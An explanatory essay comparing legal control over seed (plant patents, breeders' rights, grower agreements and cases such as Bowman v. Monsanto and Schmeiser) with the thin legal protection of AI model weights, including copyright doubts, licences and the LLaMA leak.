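# Seed Intellectual Property and Control over AI Model Weights

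## What do seeds and model weights have in common, and which rights cover each?

Seed intellectual property consists of the patents, plant breeders' rights and contracts that determine who may save and replant seed from a commercial plant variety, breed new varieties from it, or grow it for study. American farmers once did all of this freely, often with seed the government had given them. Congress passed the first plant patent law in 1930, and in 2001 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a company could hold an ordinary patent on a seed-bearing crop.

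Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Developers, lawyers and governments now dispute who may do these things and on what terms.

Few published works compare weights with seed at any length. Lawyers who write about weights mostly reason from software and databases, and lawyers who write about seed seldom mention AI, so most of the comparison has to be inferred from two separate literatures. It is worth attempting because seed companies faced a similar problem decades earlier. They sold a product that cost a great deal to create and very little to multiply, and each sale gave the buyer the means to make something new.

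### Two products that are easy to multiply

A seed carries the genetic instructions for a plant, which then produces more seed. In *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc*, a lawsuit between two seed companies, Judge Murphy (2024) described the usual ways of making a valuable new variety. Breeders develop inbred lines with interesting characteristics and cross them, or scientists insert a gene from another organism into plant cells. An inserted gene at a particular place in the plant's DNA is a trait, or transgenic event, which companies patent and license as a unit. Corteva, the plaintiff, said the work is arduous and expensive and that breeders must often repeat it for different growing environments.

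Multiplying a new plant variety takes a field and a season. *Plants, Patents, and Seed Innovation in the Agricultural Industry* (2002), a Congressional Research Service report, gives this ease of copying as the reason breeders struggle to recover their costs. Many plants replicate themselves, companies distribute them in large quantities, and a copier can sell a variety under another name, which makes the copying hard to detect.

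A trained AI model consists of two files, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post. A small run file sets out the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its artificial neurons. A much larger file holds the weights, which express the strength of the connections between those neurons. People write the run file, while an automated training process produces the weights. The weights also work with any other run file that has the same architecture, so they are the part worth taking. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also counts as weights the versions that developers save partway through training and those they produce by adapting a finished model.

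Training a commercial model costs on the order of tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in data centres, notes that once someone has taken the weights, a competitor can reuse or serve the model at negligible extra cost. Developers have long kept their weights private even when they publish papers on their models. DeepMind did this with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016, and Google and OpenAI later did the same with their language models PaLM and GPT-3. *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026) treats this as an industry norm.

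Other developers publish their weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its data and code are private or its licence imposes conditions. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) to dividing models into "open" and "closed", because a model's components can be open to different degrees. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its weights but withheld its training data.

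Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights and behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost. A developer typically gathers examples of the desired behaviour and trains the model on them until it shows that behaviour more often. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques, such as fine-tuning, that developers apply after the initial training.

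Distillation means training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) warns that the student may become a working substitute for the teacher. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, whereas fine-tuning requires its weights or a service through which their owner permits it.

### Copying, building on and checking

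Owners of seed and owners of weights try to control three acts: copying the product, building something new on it, and checking it. Suppose a soybean farmer, a rival breeder and a university agronomist each buy the same seed. The farmer copies it by saving part of the harvest and planting it the next spring. The breeder builds on it by crossing the variety with one of her own and selecting among the offspring. The agronomist checks it by growing it in trial plots beside other varieties to compare their yields.

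A company that puts a model's weights on its own servers copies them. A developer who fine-tunes the model, or distils another from its answers, builds on it. An outside tester who looks for dangerous abilities checks it. These acts overlap somewhat, since the agronomist cannot run a trial without growing more seed, but they are worth separating because the rights over seed treat them very differently.

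### The rights over seed

In 1855 the US Patent Office gave farmers about a million packages of seed, and the government kept giving seed away until 1924. By then private companies were displacing it as the main source of new varieties, but they had no practical way to patent them. The Supreme Court later gave two reasons in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. The Patent Office had regarded plants as products of nature since 1889, and patent law required a written description, which was hard to provide when a new plant might differ from an old one only in colour or perfume.

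**The Plant Patent Act of 1930** dealt with both problems. Congress accepted that a breeder's work could be an invention and required only a description as complete as reasonably possible. The Act covered plants that growers multiply asexually, such as by grafting or cuttings, so that each new plant is genetically identical to its parent. It left out plants grown from seed because people believed at the time that seedlings of new varieties would not keep the parent's traits. The first patent, in August 1931, went to Henry Bosenberg for an ever-blooming rose. Jenney (2023), in *A Guide to Seed Intellectual Property Rights*, written for an organic growers' group that opposes ordinary patents on seed, notes that Bosenberg had simply noticed the rose in his garden and propagated it.

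**The UPOV convention of 1961** established plant breeders' rights internationally. A plant breeder's right covers a new plant variety and is separate from a patent, and usually weaker. Governments adopted the convention in Paris, and it came into force in 1968 after Britain, the Netherlands and Germany ratified it, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants*. The 1978 and 1991 revisions differ on what farmers may do and on varieties very close to a protected original. The United States joined in 1981.

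**The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970** extended the same kind of right to American plants grown from seed. By then breeders generally accepted that seed could reproduce a variety true to type. Jenney writes that the American Seed Trade Association had lobbied for the law because farmers could reliably reproduce non-hybrid seed and so needed to buy it only once. To obtain a certificate, a breeder must show that the variety is new, distinct, uniform and stable. Unlike a patent applicant, the breeder does not have to show that the advance would not have been obvious to an ordinary specialist.

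The 1970 Act has two exceptions. The breeder's exemption lets anyone use a protected variety to breed a new one or to do genuine research. The farmers' privilege lets farmers save and replant seed they bought legitimately. A certificate holder can therefore stop a competitor from selling the variety, but can't stop most breeding and research that uses it.

**Diamond v. Chakrabarty (1980)** concerned a bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty had engineered to break down components of crude oil. The patent examiner had rejected claims to the organism itself, partly because it was alive. The government argued that Congress would not have needed the plant statutes of 1930 and 1970 if ordinary patents already covered living things. The Supreme Court disagreed, concluding that Congress had distinguished products of nature from human inventions, living or not, and that this bacterium was a human invention.

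**Ex parte Hibberd (1985)** extended that reasoning to crops. The Patent Office's appeal board allowed a utility patent, the ordinary patent on an invention, for maize with raised levels of the amino acid tryptophan. The utility patent statute contains no breeder's exemption or farmers' privilege, so a breeder with such a patent could restrict acts that the 1970 Act allowed. The effects of this change on seed prices and plant breeding remain in dispute.

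In **J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer (2001)**, the US Supreme Court agreed with the patent board. Pioneer, a maize breeder, had sued a dealer for reselling its seed without permission, alleging infringement of seventeen patents. The dealer replied that the plant statutes were the only source of rights over plants. Justice Breyer agreed in dissent, because a broad patent would in effect override the narrower rights that Congress had designed for crops. The majority saw no conflict. Robert Stoll, a Patent Office official, summarised its reasoning in UPOV's *J.E.M AG Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc* (2001), explaining that a utility patent is harder to obtain than a certificate and gives more protection, so the two can exist side by side. This explains why one statute did not repeal the other, but Breyer's practical concern remains, since a breeder who can satisfy the stricter test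 has little reason to accept the exceptions that come with a certificate.

Companies add contracts to these rights. Pioneer's bags carried a tag that licensed the buyer to use the seed only to produce a crop. Corteva's licences forbid customers to use its seed for breeding or research. A grower agreement, the contract a farmer accepts when buying patented seed, can limit replanting, research and use all at once.

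The patents themselves can also cover more than one generation of a plant. Corteva's patent on an insect-resistant maize event claims a seed, the plant grown from it, the seed that plant produces, and the plant grown from that second seed. Its drafters plainly had in mind a product that copies itself.

### What may cover model weights

The European Union has no comparable set of rights for model weights. The law firm Sidley Austin reports in the EU chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* that the EU has no special right in an AI system and that lawyers must assess each component under ordinary law.

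Copyright protection for model weights is doubtful in both the United States and Europe. For the United States, Henderson and Lemley (2024) stress in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the training process sets the weights' values and no person writes them. The doubt matters most for open-weight models, because their licences are essentially copyright licences, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) observes.

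The EU also has a database right, which protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The Wolters Kluwer post on databases argues that this right could cover weights. A weights file is a collection of separate numerical values, and the EU's Court of Justice has read the word "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. The investment requirement is harder to meet. In a case about horse-racing data, the court held that money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts, but money spent on creating data does not. Training appears to create the weights, so money spent on it may not count.

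The post offers two replies. The first is that weights are only numbers, and numbers already exist, some of them in the training data. This is weak, because the same reasoning would turn almost any newly created table of figures into a collection of existing ones, and the court's rule would exclude little. The second is that training might count as structuring the training data, which would be investment in presentation. This argument is better, but no court has adopted it. *Position Statement on IP Law and Artificial Intelligence* (Drexl and Hilty, 2021) treats the requirements as disputed even for collections of training data, which look much more like ordinary databases.

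A successful claim would also help only some developers, because the right belongs to companies and individuals based in the EU. American and Chinese developers would generally not qualify. For developers who did, the right would last fifteen years and could cover a fine-tuned model that still contained a substantial part of the original weights.

Patent law covers weights less readily than seed. The European Patent Office treats AI models as mathematical methods, which a developer can patent only where they contribute to a technical solution, such as a medical device or a way of processing images. Weights may form part of such an invention, but they do not qualify alone, as a list of numbers.

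In practice, developers rely mainly on trade secrets and contracts. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights can qualify, but public release generally ends the protection. The pairings with seed in the last column below are inferences, and none of the works on weights makes them.

| Protection | Does it cover weights? | Nearest equivalent for seed |
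|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Doubtful, in the view of both Henderson and Lemley and Chambers | None |
| EU database right | Disputed; Wolters Kluwer makes the case for it, against the rule on created data | Plant breeder's right, in that both are special rights outside patent and copyright |
| Patent | Only as part of a technical method or device | Utility patent, which can claim the seed and its offspring directly |
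| Trade secret | Yes, until the weights become public | Inbred parent lines that companies do not sell |
| Contract | Yes, against people who accept the terms | Grower agreement or licence tag |

Because this protection is so thin, legislators might consider creating a special right for models, as Congress did for seed in 1970. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie*, a scholar's summary of a longer study of EU copyright, concludes that nothing justifies one. The study found that most models would fail the test of authorship. Even if a model passed, copyright would protect only the particular arrangement of its algorithms, not its functionality, which is the valuable part. The scholar still sees no great risk of piracy, because developers control their models in practice. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 through an online interface without handing over the model, and developers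 can also restrict access to their training data.

This reasoning is strong for a model that stays on its owner's servers. Seed companies wanted the 1970 Act because every sale gave the buyer the means to copy the seed, and that argument doesn't apply to such a model. The reasoning is much weaker for open-weight models, whose developers have given up actual control and have only a licence left. But developers choose to publish weights, and one who regrets it can keep the next model private, whereas a seed company cannot make money from seed it never releases.

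### Where the likeness fails

Seed multiplies through ordinary use. A farmer who grows soybeans for market harvests viable seed whether or not she wants it. At a listening session that Jenney describes, small farmers feared that they might grow restricted seed without knowing it. Running an AI model loads the weights into a computer's memory temporarily but leaves no second model behind, so someone has to decide to duplicate the file. Owners of weights should therefore encounter few people who copied them by accident, and courts should find it easier to separate use from copying than they do with seed. However, one person who uploads a weights file can supply the whole world within days, while a farmer's harvest can supply only a limited number of acres.

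Seed companies also have to hand over their product. They can keep the inbred parent lines of commercial hybrids, which Murphy notes they guard carefully, but farmers must have the seed itself. The strongest AI models stay on servers their owners control, and customers receive only the outputs. This difference affects inspection as well as copying. Anyone with a bag of seed can physically grow it and look at the result, even if a contract forbids it. Examining the inside of a hosted model requires the cooperation of its owner, who has commercial and security reasons to refuse, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* acknowledges. Owners' control is still imperfect. *CloakLM* points out that developers serve models from rented hardware and shared data centres, where the same weights sit unchanged through millions of requests.

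Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on another model's answers, has no good counterpart in plant breeding. A breeder who sees a rival's insect-resistant maize learns that such maize is possible, but she needs seed, pollen or living tissue to breed from it. A rival AI developer needs only a model's answers, which the owner sells to the public. Keeping the weights secret can prevent copying and fine-tuning but not distillation, and an owner who wants to prevent that too has to restrict what customers do with the answers. The student model only approximates its teacher, however, so distillation yields less than stealing the weights.

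Seeds also copy less exactly than model weights. The 1970 Act requires only that a variety breed true with reasonable reliability. Saved seed of some crops comes close to the original, but saved seed from hybrids does not, and a farmer whose seed has declined has a reason to buy again. Every copy of a weights file is identical to the original, so nobody needs to return to the developer for a fresh one, though customers may return for a better model.

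Exact copies are also hard to withdraw. Nobel and colleagues note that developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that are already in circulation. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI. Seed companies cannot recall all the seed they have sold either, but stored seed loses its ability to sprout after some years, and a variety that nobody replants dies out. A weights file remains usable as long as someone keeps a copy and a machine that can run it.

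## Can a seller stop a buyer from making more copies?

A seller can try to prevent copying with a contract or with a property right such as a patent. A contract binds only the people who accepted it, while a patent also binds people who have never dealt with the seller. The difference matters mainly when a product passes beyond its first buyer, as seed and model weights easily do. The leading American case on replanted seed, for example, concerned beans that the farmer had bought without any licence to plant them.

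### Bowman v. Monsanto

Monsanto sold soybean seed with a patented trait, Roundup Ready, that lets the plants survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in its weedkiller Roundup. A farmer could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Buyers had to accept a grower agreement, whose terms Justice Kagan described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013). A farmer could plant the seed in only one season, then eat the crop or sell it as a commodity, usually to a grain elevator, which buys grain from farmers and resells it for food and feed. He could not save any beans to replant or supply them to anyone else for replanting. Kagan explained that Monsanto set these terms because one seed grows into a plant with dozens of genetically identical beans, each of which can grow into another such plant.

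Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, followed the agreement for his main crop each year. He also planted a second crop late in the season, which he thought too risky to justify Monsanto's prices. For that crop he bought ordinary beans from a grain elevator, which other local farmers had harvested. Most of those farmers grew Roundup Ready soybeans, so he expected many of the beans to carry the trait. He planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate, and kept seed from the plants that survived. He repeated this, sometimes adding more elevator beans, until he had harvested eight crops. Monsanto sued, and the trial court awarded it $84,456.

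Bowman's defence was patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent holder's control over a particular article ends with its authorised sale. The local farmers had sold their beans to the elevator, as Monsanto's agreement allowed, so Bowman argued that Monsanto had no further say over what a later owner did with them. Planting is also the normal use of a seed, and a buyer of a patented article is generally free to use it.

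The justices unanimously rejected this argument. A sale ends the patent holder's control only over the article sold, because the patent holder has been paid for that article and not for later copies. Bowman could have resold the elevator beans, eaten them or fed them to his animals, but he could not make more of them. He conceded that exhaustion does not extend to making a new product. Kagan concluded that planting counts as making, partly because a dictionary gives "plant and raise (a crop)" as one sense of "make", but mainly because rival seed companies could otherwise buy one batch and multiply it. Farmers would also need to buy only once, and a patent that Congress meant to last twenty years would cover a single transaction.

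The Court also relied on *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer*, where the majority had reasoned that a patent gives its holder more control than a plant variety certificate does. If exhaustion had protected Bowman, patent holders would have had less control over saved seed than certificate holders, who can usually at least prevent its sale.

Bowman had a better point than the unanimous vote suggests. The owner of a patented machine can use it for years without building another, but a farmer who plants seed gets only more seed. If planting always counts as making, buying patented seed does not by itself give a farmer the right to grow it. Kagan's practical answer was that Monsanto sells its seed with a licence to grow one crop, since "no sane farmer" would buy it otherwise, and that a farmer who somehow bought seed without a written licence might reasonably claim an implied one. The right to plant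 therefore comes from the seller's permission.

The elevator beans came with no such permission. Kagan wrote in a footnote that her conclusion held however Bowman had acquired the seed. The patent therefore gave Monsanto control over a purchase it had no part in and for which Bowman had signed no agreement. A contract alone could not have given it that control. Monsanto might have sued a local farmer who supplied beans for planting, but the farmers had sold theirs as a commodity, which the agreement permitted.

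Bowman also argued that soybeans sprout on their own unless stored carefully, so the bean, not he, had made the copies. Kagan was unimpressed by this "blame-the-bean defense". Bowman had picked beans that he expected to carry the trait, killed the plants that lacked it, and saved seed from the rest, eight times.

She did limit the ruling in response to the general point, so it does not settle every case about a self-replicating product. In another case, she wrote, the copying might happen outside the buyer's control, or it might be a necessary but incidental step in using the product for something else. For the second possibility, she cited a rule in US copyright law that lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make another copy when that is an essential step in using the program.

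The second possibility describes the ordinary use of model weights, which a computer copies into its memory only to run the model. Someone who duplicates the file to sell it, or to run it on a hundred more servers, is much closer to Bowman. This application to weights is an inference, since Kagan's opinion does not mention AI, but it suggests that a court could allow the copying needed to run a model while forbidding duplication for sale or for use on more servers.

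### Copying by accident

Wind, insects and spilled loads carry patented traits into fields whose owners never bought them. In *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a case that may have begun this way.

Percy Schmeiser had farmed in Saskatchewan for more than fifty years and grew a large amount of canola, an oilseed. Monsanto licensed Roundup Ready canola to Canadian farmers for $15 an acre. Five farmers in Schmeiser's area had switched to it, but he never bought the seed or took a licence. In 1998, tests showed that 95 to 98 percent of his 1,000 acres of canola was Roundup Ready.

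The origin of the plants remained unclear. Seed may have blown onto or near his land. Schmeiser had also sprayed Roundup around the power poles and ditches beside four of his fields, and someone may then have collected seed from the canola that survived. The trial judge found that none of the sources Schmeiser suggested could reasonably explain such a high concentration of resistant canola across a commercial crop, and concluded that he knew, or ought to have known, that he was planting it.

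The court ruled, five to four, that Schmeiser had infringed the patent. Monsanto's Canadian patent covered the modified genes and cells but not the whole plant. The majority held that growing and selling plants containing them was still "use", because it deprived Monsanto of the full enjoyment of its monopoly. It did not matter whether Schmeiser had sprayed his crop with Roundup. A tolerant crop has standby value, like insurance, since the farmer could spray it if weeds became a problem.

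The four dissenting judges started from an earlier Canadian ruling that plants, as higher life forms, are not patentable. They thought a farmer could reasonably rely on that ruling, and that Monsanto could protect itself by licensing its seed and forbidding customers to save it. This solution is weak because it would have left Monsanto with only its contracts, and Schmeiser, whose fields were full of its canola, was not a customer bound by one.

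Schmeiser lost on infringement but owed Monsanto nothing. Monsanto had chosen to claim his profits instead of damages, and a patent holder can recover only the profit that the invention caused. The judges compared his earnings with what he would have earned from ordinary canola and found no difference. His crop had sold at no premium, and the trial judge had not found that he sprayed it to control weeds. The court set aside the award against him, which the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Supreme Court Splits 5-4 and Upholds Patent on Genetically Modified Canola* gives as $19,832, and each side paid its own legal costs.

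The evidence does not support campaigners' frequent account of the case as one of a farmer punished for plants that arrived on the wind. The majority said at the outset that it was not concerned with the innocent discovery of "blow-by" plants. An unlucky farmer still has some cause for worry, because under the majority's reasoning anyone who possesses a patented plant in a commercial setting is presumed to be using it, and the farmer has to rebut that presumption. Not intending to benefit may help, but intention is otherwise generally irrelevant.

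American organic growers tried to remove this worry in advance. More than seventy-five farmers, seed sellers and agricultural organisations sued Monsanto, according to Foley & Lardner's *Monsanto Avoids Declaratory Judgment Action Brought by Organic Farmers*. They did not want Monsanto's traits in their fields, and they asked the court to declare twenty-three of its patents invalid or not infringed. After filing, they asked Monsanto for a written promise never to sue them. Monsanto refused and referred them to a statement on its website that it would not enforce its patents where trace amounts of its traits reached a farmer's field inadvertently.

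IPWatchdog's *Irrational Fear of Monsanto Does Not Support DJ* (2013) describes how the federal appeals court made Monsanto's website statement binding. The judges dismissed the suit because Monsanto's assurances had removed any real risk to the growers. Under a doctrine called judicial estoppel, Monsanto could not later contradict the assurances that had won it the case. Both sides accepted that "trace amounts" meant about one percent, the level that various seed certification standards allow.

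IPWatchdog's commentary, which strongly favours Monsanto, treats this as a full answer. It argues that the growers' request would have covered every possible act and invited them to do what Bowman did. That is a fair objection to the wording of the request, but the protection the growers received is narrow. It ends at one percent, a level that pollen from a neighbour's field could exceed without the grower doing anything. The judges did not decide what would happen above that level, because the growers had described no plans to use or sell larger amounts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In Scientific American's *Monsanto Critics Denied U.S. Supreme Court Hearing on Seed Patents*, Jim Gerritsen, president of the growers' association, said the safeguards were insufficient to protect its members' farms.

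Monsanto's lawyer, Seth Waxman, had suggested a different test in court, based on whether a farmer was taking advantage of the technology. GBH's *Monsanto Lawyer Suggests New Standard for Suing Farmers* (2013) observed that Monsanto would not have sued Schmeiser under that test, since it had produced no evidence that he sprayed his crop with Roundup. Lawyers told GBH that Waxman's remark did not bind the company. The test is attractive because it would protect a farmer with five percent contamination as well as one with half a percent, as long as neither exploited the trait.

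Model weights do not spread by accident in this way. The nearest case is probably a company that downloads a model from a public site without knowing that the uploader had no right to post it. Like a farmer with contaminated fields, the company did not ask for an unauthorised copy. However, it chose to take the file and can delete it in a moment, while the farmer cannot remove the contaminated one percent of plants without testing the field.

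### How often seed companies sue

Monsanto and its critics give similar counts of its lawsuits against farmers. The company said it had filed 145 lawsuits in fifteen years of enforcing its seed patents, settled almost 700 other matters, and gone to trial nine times between 1997 and 2008, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Anonymous Tipsters Often Prompt Monsanto Farm Investigations*. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that opposes the company, counted 144 lawsuits by January 2013, against 410 farmers and 56 small farm businesses in at least 27 states (HuffPost, 2013).

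Monsanto and its critics draw opposite conclusions. In a statement published by Hoosier Ag Today, an Indiana farm news service, Monsanto compared its 145 suits with the more than 250,000 American farmers who buy its seed each year. That is roughly one lawsuit a year for every 23,000 customers. The critics look at what happens before a case reaches court. A Center for Food Safety report found evidence of thousands of investigations, many of which led to confidential settlements. *Seed Giants vs. U.S. Farmers*, the center's later report from 2013, estimated that these settlements had cost farmers hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because the settlements are secret.

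Court awards are easier to trace. The 2013 report put Monsanto's receipts from patent suits against farmers at more than $23.5 million by the end of 2012. The company told St. Louis Public Radio that it gives what it collects to a scholarship programme, which had received $900,000 over seven years. The sums differ widely, but they cover different periods, and a total based on court awards may include money that farmers never paid.

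The low number of lawsuits could mean that few farmers saved seed, or that most who were caught preferred to settle. A Monsanto official described the second pattern to the radio station, saying that the company knocks on the door and the farmer admits saving seed. Many of the tips come from other farmers. Crops grow in open fields where neighbours can see them, and a company that suspects something can test a few leaves.

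Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, still brings such cases. Judge John Ross of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri decided one, *Bayer CropScience and Monsanto Technology LLC v. Caleb Duffy* (2025). Duffy, a soybean farmer in southeast Missouri, had signed a grower agreement in 2017. Bayer mailed him new terms each year, and under the agreement he accepted them by continuing to use the technology. In October 2022 Bayer's inspectors sampled nine of his fields, about 690 acres, and three kinds of test found the patented traits. Duffy admitted saving and replanting seed in 2020, 2021 and 2022, knowing that the licence prohibited it.

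The agreement set damages in advance at $250 for each unit of saved seed (about 140,000 seeds). Duffy had planted at least 2,198 units, so he owed $549,500. Ross had to decide whether the $250 figure was a reasonable forecast of Bayer's loss or a penalty. Bayer's expert put a fair royalty at $307 to $309 a unit, and Duffy's expert put it at $118, with an upper limit of $206 averaged over the three years. Ross accepted $250. He also permanently barred Duffy from planting or saving Bayer's patented seed without written permission, because replanting risked the uncontrolled spread of the technology.

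On the same day, Ross ordered a second Missouri farmer, Greg Duffy, to pay nearly $1 million, according to MLex's *Missouri farmer must pay nearly $1 million for replanting Bayer soybean seeds* (2025). A judgment against another farmer in the state a few months earlier exceeded $600,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Rules Farmer Owes $600K For Infringing On Seed Patent* (2024).

Caleb Duffy's case is weak evidence on any disputed point of law. He first argued that Bayer had obtained his agreement under duress and that its business model was anticompetitive, but he dropped both defences and answered Bayer's motion in one page, admitting everything. The case does show what a contract adds to a patent. Monsanto recovered nothing from Schmeiser, who had signed no agreement, because it could not show that the trait had earned him extra profit. Bayer did not have to show extra profit, because Duffy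 had already agreed to a price per unit.

### Do developers own their weights?

A developer can write similar terms into a licence for model weights, including a fixed sum for each breach. But it usually has no patent on the weights, so it would have to rely mostly on copyright against someone who never accepted the licence. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not cover weights.

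Those who argue that copyright doesn't cover weights point to what weights do, as well as to the lack of a human author. Copyright protects expression but not procedures or methods of operation, and they argue that weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output. If they are right, weights would fall outside copyright even if a person had chosen every value.

An open-source licence works because copying would be unlawful without it, so a user who breaks its conditions loses the permission and becomes an infringer. If no copyright exists, the user never needed permission. The licence may still be an enforceable contract, but Henderson and Lemley see two difficulties. Some American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves unprotected, because they hold that federal copyright law overrides it. And a contract can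 bind at most the people who dealt with the company.

California's legislature has still relied on licences. Its AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The Act separately requires such a customer to stop using the system. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the customer did not need a licence and revoking it would achieve little, so the separate duty to stop matters a great deal.

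Developers had not tested any of this when Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024. Companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against a user who broke its terms. Licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibit uses that would include making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people made such images anyway, and it was the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, who sued the owners of websites that did so. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the developers' inaction, since several are among the largest companies in the world. A developer may also prefer not to ask a court whether it owns its weights, because a loss would tell every other user that the licence was empty. Monsanto had no such reason to hesitate, at least after *J.E.M.*

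The best argument for copyright in model weights comes from ordinary software. Computers run object code, the ones and zeros that a program called a compiler produces from a programmer's text. American courts protect object code even though no person wrote those digits, so a machine's involvement doesn't by itself rule out copyright. Developers also make many choices that shape a model, including its architecture, its training data and the examples they use for fine-tuning. But a compiler translates a text that a person wrote, and training has no such text to translate. A developer's choices look more like those of a plant breeder, who picks the parents and selects among the offspring without determining each gene. Breeders never got copyright in their plants, however skilled their work, and Congress had to create a separate right to protect new varieties.

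Developers have a more promising argument in Britain. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. A developer could claim to be that person, though it would have to show that a file of weights is the kind of work the Act covers. The British government has consulted on abolishing the provision.

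The case for relying on contracts is stronger than Henderson and Lemley's word "mirage" suggests, at least against users who accepted the terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that came in the box with a telephone directory on CD-ROM. The licence forbade commercial use of the listings, which copyright did not cover. By that reasoning, a developer could hold a customer to its terms even without copyright in the weights. Courts elsewhere in the country have taken a narrower view, so the answer may depend on where the developer sues.

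Judge Easterbrook noted in *ProCD* that someone who found a copy of the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence, although copyright would still limit what the finder could do with the software on it. Bowman was in the finder's position when he bought soybeans from a grain elevator, and he lost because Monsanto had a patent. A person who found a copy of uncopyrightable weights would be bound by neither contract nor copyright.

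European courts have also considered whether weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the lyrics were therefore reproduced in the weights. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither court had to decide whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, songwriters might be able to object to the copying of a weights file even if the company that trained the model could not.

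### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders also pass pieces to each other. Anyone could then get the weights without applying to Meta or seeing its terms.

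After the leak, Meta's legal options against a person depended on whether that person had accepted its licence. Approved researchers had accepted Meta's conditions, so Meta could have sued any who passed on the files for breach of contract. Someone who simply downloaded the torrent had agreed to no conditions, so Meta would have needed a right enforceable without a contract, like the patent Monsanto enforced against Bowman.

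Trade secret law might have given Meta a claim. In the United States, a person who acquires a secret can be liable without having signed anything if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone disclosed it in breach of a duty. This is probably the best answer to the argument that terms bind only those who accepted them, and it would be a strong claim against a rival that quietly received stolen weights. It was much less useful for LLaMA because Meta had already given the files to many outside researchers, and once thousands of strangers had them, Meta could hardly argue that they were still secret.

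Meta instead sent takedown notices to websites under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The code-sharing site GitHub removed a project whose script downloaded the leaked files. Under the Act, a website avoids liability for material it promptly removes after a copyright complaint, so websites usually comply without checking whether the complaint is valid. If the person who posted the material objects, the website must restore it within about two weeks unless the complainant goes to court.

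A takedown notice can succeed without a judge considering whether copyright covers the weights. This helps developers with doubtful rights, but it makes the notices a poor guide to what the law would allow. Notices also work only against websites that respond to them. The people sharing a torrent had no common host that Meta could notify, and the files kept circulating.

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use in July 2023. Users had to accept a licence before downloading it from Meta, and anyone who passed the weights on had to include a copy of the agreement. Monsanto's agreement prohibited farmers from supplying beans to others for planting. Whether Meta's terms bind someone who receives the file without accepting the agreement depends again on whether Meta has a copyright to license.

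## Which copying rights did farmers keep, and do they hold in court?

Caleb Duffy, the Missouri farmer who owed Bayer $549,500 for replanting his own soybeans, would have owed nothing if Bayer had relied only on a plant variety certificate, because the farmers' privilege in the 1970 Act would have let him replant. That privilege does not apply to patents or grower agreements. Most countries that grant plant breeders' rights allow some replanting, though the international rules now allow less than they did in the 1970s. India adopted a much broader privilege in 2001, and a dispute over potatoes for Lay's chips tested how far farmers could rely on it.

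### How the privilege narrowed

The 1978 version of the UPOV convention required a breeder's permission to produce seed for commercial marketing, offer it for sale or sell it. It did not mention farmers who replanted part of their own harvest. They were free to do so only because the breeder's right did not cover this.

The 1991 version extended the breeder's right to any reproduction of the variety, including replanting. Article 15(2) lets each government choose whether to make an exception for farmers who replant their own harvest on their own land, "within reasonable limits" and with safeguards for the breeder. The exception does not cover selling or swapping seed with a neighbour. Whether farmers may replant therefore depends on their government. Stop UPOV, a campaign by more than 400 groups of farmers, Indigenous peoples and their allies, goes too far when it describes the convention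 as making it illegal to save or replant seed.

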